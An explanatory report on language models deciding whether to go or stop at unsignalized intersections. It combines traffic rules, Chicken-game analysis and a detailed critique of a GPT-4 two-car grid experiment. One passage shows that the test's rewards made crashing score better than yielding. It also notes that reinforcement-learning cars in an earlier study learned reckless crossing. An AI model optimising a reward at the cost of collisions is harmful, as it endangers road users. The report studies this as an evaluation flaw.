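# Language models deciding when to cross at unsignalized intersections: crashes, early stopping and how to measure them

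## Right of way without traffic lights, and how a language model comes to drive

An unsignalized intersection has no traffic lights. It may have stop signs, yield signs or no signs, and drivers work out who crosses first from any signs, a few legal rules and what they can see of one another. Since about 2023, researchers have used language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to make this decision, and some carmakers now sell cars whose driving software contains a model from this family. The choice is between going and stopping. It is hard because two drivers make it at nearly the same moment, and the right choice for one depends on what the other does.

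### Kinds of junction and their rules

The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) classifies junctions without traffic lights by their signs. Its *About Intersection Safety* defines a junction as stop-controlled if at least one approach has a stop sign, yield-controlled if at least one has a yield sign, and uncontrolled if no approach has either. Uncontrolled junctions are typically on very quiet rural or residential roads. Stop-controlled junctions include two-way stops, where only the minor road has signs and traffic on the major road keeps moving, and all-way stops, where every driver must stop and the signs don't determine who goes first.

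In 2022, 12,036 people died in US crashes involving an intersection, 4,204 of them at intersections with signals and 7,832, or 65 percent, at intersections without (FHWA includes driveway entrances in both counts). SlashGear's *This Is The Leading Cause Of Fatal Intersection Accidents* took FHWA's totals for 2018 to 2022 as evidence that missing traffic lights are the leading cause of such deaths, but the totals don't establish that. Unsignalized intersections are the most common type in the country, and calculating the risk per crossing would require a count of the cars that cross them.

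*Traffic Safety Facts 2023*, the yearly compilation of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives a finer division. Of 12,929 vehicles in fatal crashes at intersections in 2023, 4,177 had no traffic control device, 2,540 had a stop sign and 4,911 had a signal. Because NHTSA counts vehicles here rather than crashes, a car on the major road of a two-way stop may well be among those with no device. The statistics have a more basic limit for someone testing a driving model, because they contain no human crash rate per encounter. An encounter is one approach of two or more cars whose paths cross and whose arrival times are close enough to conflict.

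Priority rules vary by place. The table gives California's, taken from the California DMV's *California Driver’s Handbook* and the statutes as reprinted in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2025) and Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023).

| Junction | Who yields in California |
|---|---|
| No signs | Drivers yield to a car that has already entered. If two enter at the same time, the driver on the left yields; at a T-junction, the driver on the road that ends yields. |
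| Yield sign | The driver facing the sign slows down and, if necessary, stops to let others pass. |
| Two-way stop | The driver facing the sign stops, then yields to any car close enough to be an immediate hazard. Having yielded, that driver may go, and the others must give way. |
| All-way stop | Everyone stops, and the first to arrive goes first. If two enter at the same time, the driver on the left yields. |

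A driver turning left must also give way to oncoming traffic that is dangerously close. NHTSA teaches American drivers much the same order (first to stop, then farthest right, then straight ahead before left turn) but ranks "When in Doubt, Bail Out" above all of these rules. California DMV likewise advises drivers never to assume that others will give way, and to give up their own right of way when that helps prevent a collision.

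### What the rules leave open

Much depends on what counts as arriving at the same time. Denning's *Who Has the Right of Way?* explains North Carolina's answer, which goes back to a 1971 case, *Dawson v. Jennette*. Two cars arrive at approximately the same time if the driver on the left, considering distances, speeds and other circumstances, should reasonably fear a collision unless he waits. Arriving a fraction of a second earlier does not decide who goes first. The rule is sensible for a court judging a crash afterward, but it is less help to two approaching drivers, who may each make a reasonable estimate and reach different conclusions.

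One can put the difficulty in numbers with a measure called time advantage, which Rahmani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, use to study how cars negotiate. It is the difference between the two cars' estimated arrival times at the conflict point, the place where their paths cross or merge, assuming that both hold their present speed:

time advantage = d₂/v₂ − d₁/v₁

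Here d is a car's distance to the conflict point, v is its speed, and the subscript 1 marks the car that gets there first. Suppose one car is 30 metres away at 10 metres per second and the other is 36 metres away at 12 metres per second. Both are three seconds out, so the time advantage is zero. If the second driver slows to 9 metres per second, that car is four seconds out and the first has an advantage of one second. The order of arrival, on which the rule depends, is therefore partly a result of what the drivers decide, and a driver who wants to go first can speed up to arrive first.

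The law also specifies less than driver handbooks suggest. Kitsap Daily News points out that in Washington state the rule that the first driver to arrive at an all-way stop goes first comes from the driver guide. The statute only requires a driver who has stopped to yield to cars in the junction or dangerously near it. According to *Four Way Stops*, from Harford County Sheriff's Office, Maryland law grants no one the right of way and only specifies to whom each driver must yield. For the rest, the office recommends eye contact, patience and courtesy. Britain has no tie-break at unmarked crossroads, where, RAC explains, nobody has priority. The instruction "yield to the car on the right" would therefore give a model a rule that applies only in some countries.

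When four cars reach an all-way stop together, each must wait for the car on its right, so none can go. California's tie rule mentions only two vehicles, and applying it to each neighbouring pair produces this same deadlock. With three cars, one has an empty road on its right and can go first. Human drivers usually resolve the four-car case with a wave or by one of them creeping forward, but a model given only positions and speeds cannot detect the wave.

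### Two cars, two actions

Most of the research uses a simpler case, two cars on crossing paths. Tong, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Human-like Decision-making at Unsignalized Intersection using Social Value Orientation*, give the usual justification, which is that an encounter of many vehicles can be split into pairs, although pairs don't capture a case like the ring of four cars. They fix the routes and let the cars control only their speed, because what matters inside a junction is how far each car has got along its route. They treat the conflict as beginning at the first point on each path less than 5 metres from where the paths cross. If each car can only make a single choice between going and stopping, there are four possible outcomes.

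| | Car B goes | Car B stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Car A goes** | Both enter, and may crash | A passes first |
| **Car A stops** | B passes first | Both wait |

Two of these outcomes are what everyone wants, and it hardly matters for safety which one occurs. The priority rules exist to pick one of them. Each outcome in the table depends on what both cars do. "Go" is the right choice for A if B stops and the wrong one if B goes, so a tester who sees only A's answer cannot tell whether it was right. General caution is no substitute for a rule, because if both drivers follow NHTSA's advice to bail out when in doubt, both wait.

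Of the two bad outcomes, both cars waiting is easier to undo than both going. Waiting cars can try again a second later, and researchers call it a deadlock only if neither clears the junction within a set time. Cars that have both chosen to go can still stop, but only until some point on the approach. To stop within a distance d, a car moving at speed v needs a deceleration of v²/2d. Rahmani and colleagues use this expression as the basis for their measure of how hard a driver has to brake. At 10 metres per second, or 36 kilometres per hour, a car 25 metres from the conflict point needs 2 metres per second squared, which passengers barely notice. At 10 metres it needs 5, a hard stop. At 5 metres it needs 10, more than ordinary tyres can reliably deliver even on a dry road.

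Two errors follow from this, and the rest of this report is about them. The first is simultaneous entry, where both cars enter the conflict area at the same time. This directly causes the crashes in the studies discussed here. The second is the needless stop, where a car either stops for a conflict that does not exist or makes an early stop, which means stopping before the last position from which it could still have yielded. In the example above, a car that stops 40 metres out makes an early stop, because it gives up its turn long before it has to.

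Needless stops seem to carry risks on the road, but a simulation that counts only crashes does not penalize them. Rahmani and colleagues studied automated cars at unsignalized intersections where all approaches had equal right of way, using recordings from Waymo in six US cities and from Lyft in Palo Alto. The automated cars kept larger safety margins than human drivers did, but their caution could also put human drivers in situations they did not expect, which the researchers consider potentially unsafe. Waymo's and Lyft's cars differed noticeably from each other, so an automated car's caution must depend partly on how its maker built it. The study was not about language models, and the researchers inferred danger from how the cars moved, not from crashes. Their findings are still a reason to count needless stops as errors and not as a safety bonus.

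### Three ways to put a language model in charge

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Given the beginning of a text, it computes a probability for each possible next token. A program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and answer questions. Nothing in this procedure is specific to driving, so at a junction the model relies on what it has learned from text, including traffic rules. If the program picks tokens partly at random, the same situation can produce "go" on one run and "stop" on the next.

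The simplest way to make such a model drive is to describe the scene in words and ask it what to do. A program writes out each car's position and speed, lists the permitted actions, and reads the model's reply. A simulator then carries out the chosen action. The GPT-4 cars in the first test below work this way. So does DiLu, a 2023 research system from a Shanghai group that includes several of Tong's co-authors, in which a language model drives on a simulated highway by choosing among a few manoeuvres, such as speeding up or changing lane. This method is easy to test and leaves a written answer to inspect, but it relies on another system to detect the other car and measure its speed correctly. The model also takes time to reply, and a car approaching at 10 metres per second travels 10 metres for every second it waits.

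In a second arrangement, the model makes the tactical choice and a conventional controller moves the car. Hao Sha and colleagues built LanguageMPC this way in 2023. The language model reads a description of the traffic and works out which vehicle needs attention and what to do about it. The system then turns that conclusion into settings for a standard model predictive controller, which repeatedly calculates the best movements for the next few seconds and carries out the first of them. Like DiLu, LanguageMPC is a research system that its developers ran in simulation. A crash count alone can't separate the model's performance from the controller's, because the controller may brake hard enough to prevent a crash after a bad "go" from the model, or carry out a good "stop" too late. A tester therefore has to record the model's decisions and the controller's actions separately.

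The third arrangement, a vision-language-action model (VLA), takes in camera images instead of a written description and outputs a driving path or the controls themselves. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey mainly about robots, describes three parts that modern VLAs share. A visual encoder turns images into lists of numbers. A language model combines these with the instruction and, in some systems, with readings of the machine's own state. An action decoder then turns the result into movement. Some decoders produce actions as tokens, one after another, as a chatbot produces words, which is slow when an action has many components. Others compute the numbers for the whole action directly.

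Many VLAs also predict a series of future actions from a single observation. Li and colleagues note that this makes movement smoother and that the system replans less often. Replanning less often matters at a junction, because a car that has already planned its next two seconds may be slow to respond if another car changes its behavior during the first second. Such a system may also have no explicit "go" or "stop", so the tester has to infer the choice by checking whether the path runs through the conflict point or ends short of it.

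NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, released in January 2026, is a current example. It takes video as input and produces a driving path and a written explanation. NVIDIA offered this large model to researchers and developers for training smaller ones, not to run in a car itself.

Li and colleagues, writing in April 2026, describe driving VLAs as systems under development, which is true of most of the research, but carmakers had already begun selling them. The Chinese company Li Auto introduced a VLA driving model with its i8 electric SUV in 2025. XPeng, a competitor, presented a second-generation VLA in November 2025 and announced that it would reach customers' cars from early 2026. According to XPeng, this version goes from images to actions without translating them into language, so a car with a VLA does not necessarily reason in words. Both companies sell these systems as driver assistance, which a human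 at the wheel must supervise. Drivers will therefore prevent some crashes by braking, so crash records from the road measure the combined performance of the model and the driver.

### Open loop and closed loop

How much a test can reveal about any of these systems depends on whether the model's choices affect what happens next in the test. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, distinguish between open-loop and closed-loop operation for driving models in general. In open-loop operation, the model produces a fixed path from an initial observation and gets no feedback. In closed-loop operation, the simulator queries the model at every step, and each new observation reflects what has happened since the last one, including the model's own actions.

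An open-loop test at a junction usually consists of a recorded or fixed scene and a comparison: what did the model choose, and what did the human driver do? This resembles the way most VLAs learn. In behaviour cloning, the common method, developers collect N examples of a situation s and an expert's action a, and adjust the model π to make the average error small:

L = (1/N) Σ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ)

The function ℓ measures how far the model's action lies from the expert's. The formula has no term for a collision or for the other car's response, and a test that scores agreement with recordings leaves out both too. Suppose the human driver in a recording stopped and waved the other car through. The test marks a model wrong for answering "go", although on the road the other driver might have waited and both cars would have crossed safely. A model that always copies the human gets full marks, but the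 test doesn't show what it would do if the other car hesitated. An open-loop test can show that a model has learned a priority rule, but it contains only one choice by one car, while crashes and deadlocks depend on what both cars do over several seconds.

Closed-loop testing fixes this only if the other car can respond too. Rahmani and colleagues note in their 2026 survey that popular traffic simulators, such as SUMO and CARLA, typically move the surrounding vehicles by simple rules or by replaying recorded trajectories. With a replayed car, the model under test sees the results of its own actions, but the other car follows its recorded path regardless. A model that always goes will pass every time if the recorded driver yielded, but if the recorded driver went first, it will crash into a car that might have braked in reality. Either way, the other car's choice is fixed before the run begins,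 so the test covers only half of the go-or-stop table.

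## A first test: two GPT-4 cars choosing go or stop

In an early test from Columbia University, Wang, Duan and colleagues had GPT-4 drive both cars across an unsignalized intersection on a small grid (*Can LLMs Understand Social Norms in Autonomous Driving Games?*, 2024). OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and has replaced it several times since, so the crash rate should not be read as an estimate for a current system. The test is still worth examining in detail because it is simple enough to check by hand and because later work has repeated its conclusion unchanged. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) cites it for the finding that social norms emerge among such cars and that the cars drive conservatively when a collision threatens.

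### The grid and the prompts

The junction is a grid of 9 by 9 cells. A green car drives east along Road 1 and a red car drives south along Road 2. The roads cross in the central cell, (5,5). At each time step, each car either goes forward one cell or stops. The cars crash if both enter the central cell in the same step. The last cell in which a car can yield is (4,5) for the green car and (5,4) for the red car. Wang and colleagues count a stop anywhere else as an early stop.

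At every step the program sends GPT-4 a separate request for each car. A general message describes the roads, the permitted moves and the rewards. A second message names the car by its colour, gives its location and score so far, and lists where the other cars are. GPT-4 replies with a move and the cell it will lead to. The program moves the cars only when it has both replies, so neither request can include the other car's next move. Wang and colleagues kept the requests separate because a shared request would have let GPT-4 use each car's private information to steer the other.

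The requests contain no history either. The prompt for a car beside the centre doesn't show how long it has waited or which car got there first, so GPT-4 can't apply the rule that the first to arrive goes first. While both cars wait, their positions stay the same and only the score changes between requests, dropping by 2 each step. If GPT-4 answers "stop" five times and then "go", either the lower score or chance caused the switch.

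Wang and colleagues set GPT-4's temperature to 0.1, which leaves little to chance. Before picking a token, the software in effect raises each option's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. If GPT-4 favored "stop" by 60 to 40 at a temperature of 1, the odds at 0.1 would be (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. Repeated runs from the same starting cells are therefore more alike than 50 different encounters would be. Wang and colleagues also capped replies at ten tokens, which is enough for a move and a location but not for written reasoning.

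### Forty-eight of fifty

In 48 of 50 runs with only the red and green cars on the grid, one car yielded and both completed their trips. The other two runs ended in a crash. The red car averaged 1.42 early stops per run, while the green car made none. Both cars also tended to stop several times in the cells beside the centre, regardless of where the other car was.

Wang and colleagues then added one to four white background cars, which go at every step whatever the other cars do. All 50 runs in each of these four conditions ended without a crash. This was a better score than without the white cars, but they hardly made the test harder. Wang and colleagues chose their starting cells, (5,2), (5,3), (4,5) and (5,5), so that no car would run into them. Suppose the red and green cars start in the outermost cells, (5,1) and (1,5), which fits this arrangement. The last white car then reaches the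 centre at step 3 and leaves it at step 4, the earliest that a red or green car can enter. Neither can catch a white car on its own road, since no car moves faster than one cell per step. The only collision left to avoid is the one between red and green, as before. The white cars may have changed GPT-4's replies simply by appearing in the prompt, but the results don't show whether they did.

The paper exists in two versions, and the second, dated 1 September 2024, is the better one to cite. The first has only 10 runs for each condition with background cars, compared with 50 in the second. It also contains leftover drafting notes and a table for a second experiment, on a highway, with numbers identical to those in the intersection table. That table shows two failures in 50 runs, but the text beside it reports no highway crashes. The second version adds a test with a different reward for going.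 In both versions, the main result is 48 successes in 50 runs, with crashes in runs 6 and 37.

### The two crashes

In run 6, the red car did not stop early. The green car never stopped early, so if both cars started at the edge, they reached the cells beside the centre together after three steps. Both then chose "go" in the same step, and the program moved them into the central cell.

Run 37 took longer to go wrong. The red car stopped early and fell behind, so when the green car reached (4,5), the centre was free and the red car was too far back to enter it. The green car could have gone safely but stopped, and the red car moved up to (5,4), level with it again. Both waited, and then both chose "go" in the same step.

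The red car's early stop in run 37 had already settled who should cross first, but the green car did not go. If the two had shared a norm about who goes first, the green car would have gone. Wang and colleagues view the mutual waiting more favourably, comparing it to the behaviour of human drivers and the "go" that ends it to a driver who breaks the stalemate. They add that a human could still brake on seeing the other car move, and say that a Markov game, their formal model of the encounter, cannot simulate this. But a Markov game with smaller cells and shorter steps could, because a car could start to move, see the other start too, and stop.

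Their abstract goes further and reports that norms "evolve" among the cars. Norms could not evolve in this design, because GPT-4 does not learn during the test and each request starts with no memory of earlier ones. Any regularity must come from its training or from the wording of the prompt. Tests of newer models have not confirmed the study's conclusion. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) tested five of them on 6,924 moments from recorded encounters between pedestrians and vehicles, and they generally struggled to coordinate with people. GPT-5.4-Mini did lower the probability of a collision, but only by going first less often.

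### What the rewards asked for

Wang and colleagues gave each car the goal of completing its trip with the highest possible total reward. A car lost 2 points at each step, whether it went or stopped, and 5 points for a crash. If a crash ends the game, a car can get a higher total by crashing, because it then stops losing points at each step.

A car in the cell beside the centre needs five more moves to reach the ninth cell of its road. The table gives its score from that point on, first with the original reward for going and then with the one Wang and colleagues tried next, which had no penalty for going. The table assumes that the trip ends in the ninth cell, that a crash subtracts 5 from the score instead of that step's usual penalty, and that nothing more is subtracted after a crash.

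| What happens next | Going costs 2 | Going costs 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The car goes while the other stops, and finishes its trip | −10 | 0 |
| The car stops once while the other goes, then finishes | −12 | −2 |
| Both go and crash | −5 | −5 |

With the original rewards, crashing loses half as many points as reaching the far side unimpeded. Crashing scores better even when points are counted from the start of the trip, since driving straight into a crash loses 11 points and crossing without stopping loses 16. Crashing still loses the fewest points if the trip ends only when the car leaves the grid, which adds 2 points to the loss for finishing, or if the crash penalty is added to the step's usual penalty, which brings the loss for a crash to 7. A crash penalty of 15 would have made yielding for one step the better choice under any of these assumptions.

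The assumption that a crash ends the game does matter. If the cars had to drive on afterwards, the penalty would be 5 for the crash and 8 for the remaining four moves, a total of 13, and yielding at 12 would be slightly better. Chen, Di and Li, in the same Columbia group, had built an earlier form of this game in *Social Learning for Sequential Driving Dilemmas* (2023), where a crash did end it, so the assumption is reasonable for the 2024 program. GPT-4's prompt may not have made this clear, and a model without that information could reasonably have counted further penalties after a crash.

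With a reward of 0 for going, the incentives make sense for the first two steps of waiting. Yielding for one step loses 2 points and yielding for two loses 4, both less than a crash. At the third step, crashing again carries the smaller penalty, so even these rewards eventually favor hitting the other car over continuing to wait.

### Was GPT-4 maximising its reward?

Under the original rewards, two cars that each maximised their own total would have crashed in every run, but GPT-4's cars crashed in only two of 50. For such cars, changing the reward for going should have cut crashes sharply, because it made yielding the better choice. GPT-4's success rate went from 0.96 to 0.94, a difference of one crash, which is far too small to count as a change. If GPT-4 understood that a crash ended the game, it was not maximising each car's total.

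The change did reduce early stops, though, from 1.42 to 0.48 per run. Yet an early stop lowers the trip's total by 2 points under both sets of rewards, because it adds one step at −2. The difference is that a car several cells from the centre gains nothing on a single step by going when both moves score −2, but gains 2 points when going scores 0. The fall in early stops is what one would expect if the model compared the numbers printed next to "go" and "stop" without adding up the rest of the trip, which would be hard to do in a ten-token reply. But Wang and colleagues tested only one change to one number, and a different edit to the prompt might have had a similar effect.

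In the 2023 study, Chen, Di and Li trained cars by reinforcement learning, in which a program plays the game repeatedly and adjusts its choices to raise its score. As in the GPT-4 test, each step and each crash lowered the score. In many of the situations they tested, the trained cars scored better by crossing aggressively than by yielding, even against another aggressive car. Training can make a car reckless if the crash penalty is too low for the length of the trip. GPT-4, by contrast, only read the numbers. It had also learned from a great deal of text in which crashes are bad, so the word "crash" may have influenced its choices more than the number 5 beside it.

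Evidence from other games makes that plausible. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the wording of this game for four models. The larger models cooperated nearly every time, whatever the payoffs, when the moves were called Cooperate and Defect, but their play became mixed and noisy when the moves were called Circle and Square. In *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, Nakajima (2026) swapped the names of the moves without changing the payoffs, and GPT-4.1 chose by name rather than by payoff. A similar check at the junction would replace "go", "stop" and "crash" with neutral words and keep the numbers. If GPT-4's cars then crashed far more often, that would show that the original wording had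 been helping them avoid crashes.

A developer's general training may also contribute. Bao, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Probing Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving Behavior*, gave three models text descriptions of merging, cycling and crosswalk situations. In the two freeway scenarios, GPT-4o, a successor of GPT-4, picked the most cautious option more often than DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 combined. Behind a cyclist, though, Llama 3.1 picked it every time. These tests were open-loop, so they measure which options a model tends to choose, not how an encounter ends.

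### How much of the stopping was needless

Two cars that start at equal distances from the centre and never stop will meet there. One stop by either car prevents this. If the red car stops for one step, the green car enters the centre while the red car moves up to (5,4). A step later, the green car has left and the red car can enter. On this grid, it doesn't matter where the red car stops, because cars start and stop instantly and a stop always delays the car by one step.

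An average of 1.42 early stops over 50 runs makes 71 in all. At most one per run can have been useful. Run 6 had none and the one in run 37 did not help, so at most 48 of the 71 were useful and at least 23, about a third, were needless. The true share is probably higher, because some runs may have had several early stops and others none. With going at 0, the average of 0.48 makes 24 early stops in 50 runs. That is fewer than one per run, so this reasoning cannot show that any of them were needless.

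This leaves out the stops beside the centre, which may have been the larger waste. Once the red car is one step behind, the green car only has to keep moving. If it stops at (4,5) instead, the red car catches up and the two must break the tie again, which they failed to do in run 37. An early stop therefore helps only if the other car keeps going, and a count of one car's stops doesn't show whether it did. For each stop, a tester should record whether the other car was close enough to enter the centre on the next step.

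### Red and green

GPT-4 drove both cars, so a difference between their prompts must explain why one stopped early in run after run and the other never did. Wang and colleagues suggest that the red car's model tends to be cautious and courteous, but the green car had the same model. The most conspicuous difference between the prompts is the cars' names, "red" and "green".

GPT-4 read the cars' colours as words, and since red means stop and green means go in traffic, the names may have prompted the red car to stop. This is an inference that the study did not test. The colours seem to be left over from the 2023 game, which also had green cars on Road 1 and red ones on Road 2. They did no harm there, because the trained cars used locations and the colours only distinguished them in a drawing.

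GPT-4 does associate colours with concepts. Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss (2024), in *Large Language Models estimate fine-grained human color-concept associations*, asked it to rate how strongly 71 colours go with 70 concepts, including driving, safety and speed, and its ratings correlated with people's at 0.67 on average. They did not ask about "stop" and "go", and an association in a rating task may not affect a driving decision. Still, wording can affect a model's choice more than the facts of an encounter do. In the freeway-merging scenario of Bao and colleagues, asking in French instead of English shifted the models' choices more than four times as much, on a standardised scale, as the difference in arrival times did.

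Loaded names do not always change the outcome, however, so their effect has to be checked case by case. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) had models share a common resource in the roles of king and peasant, then repeated the game with the neutral names Agent D and Agent A. With either set of names, GPT-4o-mini exhausted the resource in all five runs and GPT-4o sustained it in all five.

Other explanations are possible. If the red car drove from north to south, as the description of Road 2 suggests, the green car approached from its right. The red car then had to yield under the American tie rule, and GPT-4 may have applied a rule it had read many times. But the cell numbering fits a red car driving north equally well, and in that case the green car had to yield. The general message may also have described one road or car before the other, and GPT-4 may have followed that order. *Theory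 of Scene* (2026) found that identical agents given the same list of targets followed the list's order in 93.8 percent of their decisions.

Swapping the cars' names would distinguish between these explanations. The tester would call the car on Road 1 "red" and the car on Road 2 "green", change nothing else, and repeat the 50 runs. Another set of runs would keep the original names but have the car on Road 2 approach from the opposite direction.

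| If the early stops come from | After swapping the names | After reversing Road 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The colour names | The car on Road 1, now "red", stops early | The red car still stops early |
| The rule about the car on the right | The car on Road 2 still stops early | The green car stops early |
| The order of description | The car on Road 2 still stops early | The red car still stops early |

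More than one of these may contribute, so the results could be mixed. The difference between the cars is large, 1.42 stops against none, so 50 runs per condition should be enough to detect whether it moves from one car to the other. In a shorter version without complete runs, the tester places the cars three cells from the centre, asks for a single move many times under each set of names, and counts the stops.

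The test also needs a condition with neutral names. "A" and "B" are not enough on their own, because *Theory of Scene* also found that agents may sort by name when their lists disagree, and *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models favoured the letter A as a move even when it came second. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) has a workable design, used for a different two-player game. It combines three pairs of letters with both ways of assigning them and both listing orders, which gives twelve variants in which every letter appears equally often in every role. The same design at the junction would combine three pairs of names with the two roads and the two orders of description, for a total of 600 runs at 50 per variant.

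The neutral condition matters most for the crash rate. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* that copies of one model tend to make the same choice when nothing distinguishes them, so at a junction both stop or both go. The names "red" and "green" distinguish the two cars. If the names caused the early stops, they acted as an informal priority rule and explain part of the 96 percent success rate. Two cars with neutral names might then crash more often than two times in 50, and in a system that describes real traffic to a model in words, a car's colour could influence which car yields.

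## Why both cars enter at once

The game of Chicken is a standard game-theory model of the go-or-stop choice at a junction. In its usual form, two drivers head straight for each other, and each must swerve or hold course without knowing what the other will do. At a junction, stopping corresponds to swerving and going to holding course. The model shows how two drivers who both want to avoid a crash can still have one, and the downside of preventing this by making each of them more careful.

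### Chicken with numbers

In the GPT-4 test, once going carried no penalty, a car lost nothing by passing first, 2 points by stopping and 5 by crashing. In a single round, stopping lost 2 points whatever the other car did.

| This car's score | Other car goes | Other car stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Go** | −5 | 0 |
| **Stop** | −2 | −2 |

Stopping is better if the other car is certain to go, and going is better if it is certain to stop. Of the four outcomes, only the two in which one car goes and the other stops are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither driver could do better by changing only their own choice. But the table is the same for both drivers, so it gives neither a reason to be the one who stops.

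In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random, with the same probability of going. Let q be the probability that the other car goes. Going then scores −5q on average and stopping scores −2, and the two are equal when q = 0.4. If each car goes with probability 0.4, neither driver can gain by changing. Both cars go in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent of encounters, one goes in 48 percent and both stop in 36 percent. The drivers run a 16 percent risk of a crash for an average score of −2, the same score they would get by always stopping.

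A larger crash penalty makes both drivers less likely to go. In equilibrium, each driver goes with a probability equal to the penalty for stopping divided by the penalty for a crash. If stopping loses 2 points and a crash loses 100, that probability is 0.02, so both drivers go in one encounter out of 2,500 and both stop in 96 percent of encounters. No finite penalty reduces the probability to zero, because a driver who knew that the other would always stop could go without risk.

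### Waiting for someone to move

Two cars that have both stopped must choose again. Suppose each goes with probability p in every round, independently of the other, until at least one of them moves. In any round both go with probability p² and both wait with probability (1 − p)². The waiting therefore ends in a given round with probability 1 − (1 − p)², which equals p(2 − p), and this leads to two formulas:

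crash probability = p² / [p(2 − p)] = p/(2 − p)

expected number of rounds = 1/[p(2 − p)]

| Probability of going, p | Crash probability per encounter | Expected rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 25% | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 5.3% | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 50 |

Without a shared rule, more cautious cars crash less often but wait longer. Multiplying the formulas for crash probability and waiting time gives 1/(2 − p)², which is close to a quarter when p is small, so cutting the crash probability to a tenth makes the wait about ten times as long. If a round takes one second, the most careful pair in the table needs 50 seconds to clear a junction and still crashes once in 200 encounters.

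Drivers also have more reason to go when they expect a long wait. Suppose each extra round of waiting loses 2 more points. Going scores −5p, as before. Stopping loses 2 points and, with probability 1 − p, leads to the same choice again, which is also worth −5p. The two options are equal when 5p² = 2, so p rises from 0.4 to about 0.63 and the crash probability rises to 46 percent.

To interpret test results, a tester can multiply the crash rate by the average number of rounds, counting only rounds in which both cars could enter. If the two cars choose independently with the same fixed probability, the product should fall between a quarter and 1, apart from sampling error. A lower value suggests that something distinguishes the cars, such as a priority rule or a name. A higher value suggests that they tend to switch to "go" in the same round.

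### What a convention adds

A convention such as "the car on the right goes" sets p to 1 for one car and 0 for the other. The encounter ends in the first round without a crash, and the average loss per car falls from 2 points to 1. Neither driver gains by breaking the convention if the other follows it.

Two cars that independently go with the same probability p can't match this, whatever the value of p. The probability that exactly one goes is 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. *Theory of Scene* proves the general case: two agents that draw independently from one distribution over K options choose differently with probability at most 1 − 1/K, whatever the model, prompt or temperature. Copies of a model therefore need some difference between them and a rule that uses it to assign roles.

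Traffic modellers often build such a rule in. Li, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections*, make one car in each pair the leader. Until both cars have entered, priority goes first to the car nearer the entrance and otherwise largely follows the order that NHTSA teaches. The follower prepares for the worst move the leader could make, and the leader assumes that the follower will do so. They compare this with an earlier model in which cars chose "stop" or "go" from a table of payoffs, and almost half of the runs with six cars ended in deadlock. The earlier model had no leader rule, but its payoffs also ignored the cars' motion, so the missing rule may not be the only cause of the deadlocks.

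A convention's safety depends on how reliably the cars judge who has priority. If each car independently misjudges this one time in 100, the car that should stop goes by mistake in about 1 percent of encounters and usually enters at the same time as the car that has priority. The resulting crash probability is twice that of the most careful pair in the table above, but there is almost no waiting.

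### Sequential Chicken

Real drivers also adjust their speed as they approach the junction, which gives them many chances to settle who goes first before the situation becomes dangerous. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models this for an automated vehicle that meets another vehicle at an unsigned intersection, or a pedestrian crossing the road. Its model, Sequential Chicken, divides the path to the conflict point into squares. On each turn, the two players simultaneously choose either SLOW, which moves them one square, or FAST, which moves them two. They crash if both are in the last two squares at the same time. The model measures crashes and delays as losses in seconds, so it can weigh the risk of a crash against lost time.

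Every pair of positions (y, x) is a small game of Chicken, and its four results are the positions on the next turn:

| | x chooses SLOW | x chooses FAST |
|---|---|---|
| **y chooses SLOW** | (y−1, x−1) | (y−1, x−2) |
| **y chooses FAST** | (y−2, x−1) | (y−2, x−2) |

The solution works backwards from positions where the result is known, either a crash or a safe passage. When two players are both three squares away, they crash in square 1 if both choose FAST. If both choose SLOW, they are then two squares away, and every choice on the next turn puts both of them in the crash squares. They get through only if one chooses SLOW and the other chooses FAST. When the penalty for a crash is large, each player therefore chooses SLOW about half the time, and about half of these pairs crash.

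Few pairs should still be level at that distance. Soni and Fox (2026) explain in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* that the probability of choosing SLOW rises as the players approach, and that the contest ends as soon as one slows and the other does not. Both then choose FAST, and the player in front passes first.

Sequential Chicken always leaves some risk of a crash. If a vehicle always yields, people learn that they can step in front of it, and it may hardly move. In the model, a small risk of a crash prevents this, but that risk isn't needed when everyone obeys a convention.

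Soni and Fox tested the model with a real automated vehicle, not controlled by a language model, and 27 pedestrians, who each crossed its path 20 times. They recorded 572 moments when a pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to meet. The pedestrians became more likely to slow down as the distance shrank, much as the model predicts. But in the best fit, a crash was only as bad as a 3-second delay. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second and a passenger could cut its power at any time, so the pedestrians had little to fear. The experiment supports the model's account of when people yield, at least at this speed, but it can't provide a crash rate for ordinary traffic.

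### Language models playing Chicken in writing

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of language models on this kind of game. It used GPT-5.1 to turn entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short stories, each with the structure of one of six two-player games. In 379 of them the game is Chicken, and the parties are organisations or officials in a standoff rather than drivers. Each of 15 models played against itself, reading a story from each side in separate requests and choosing an action for that side.

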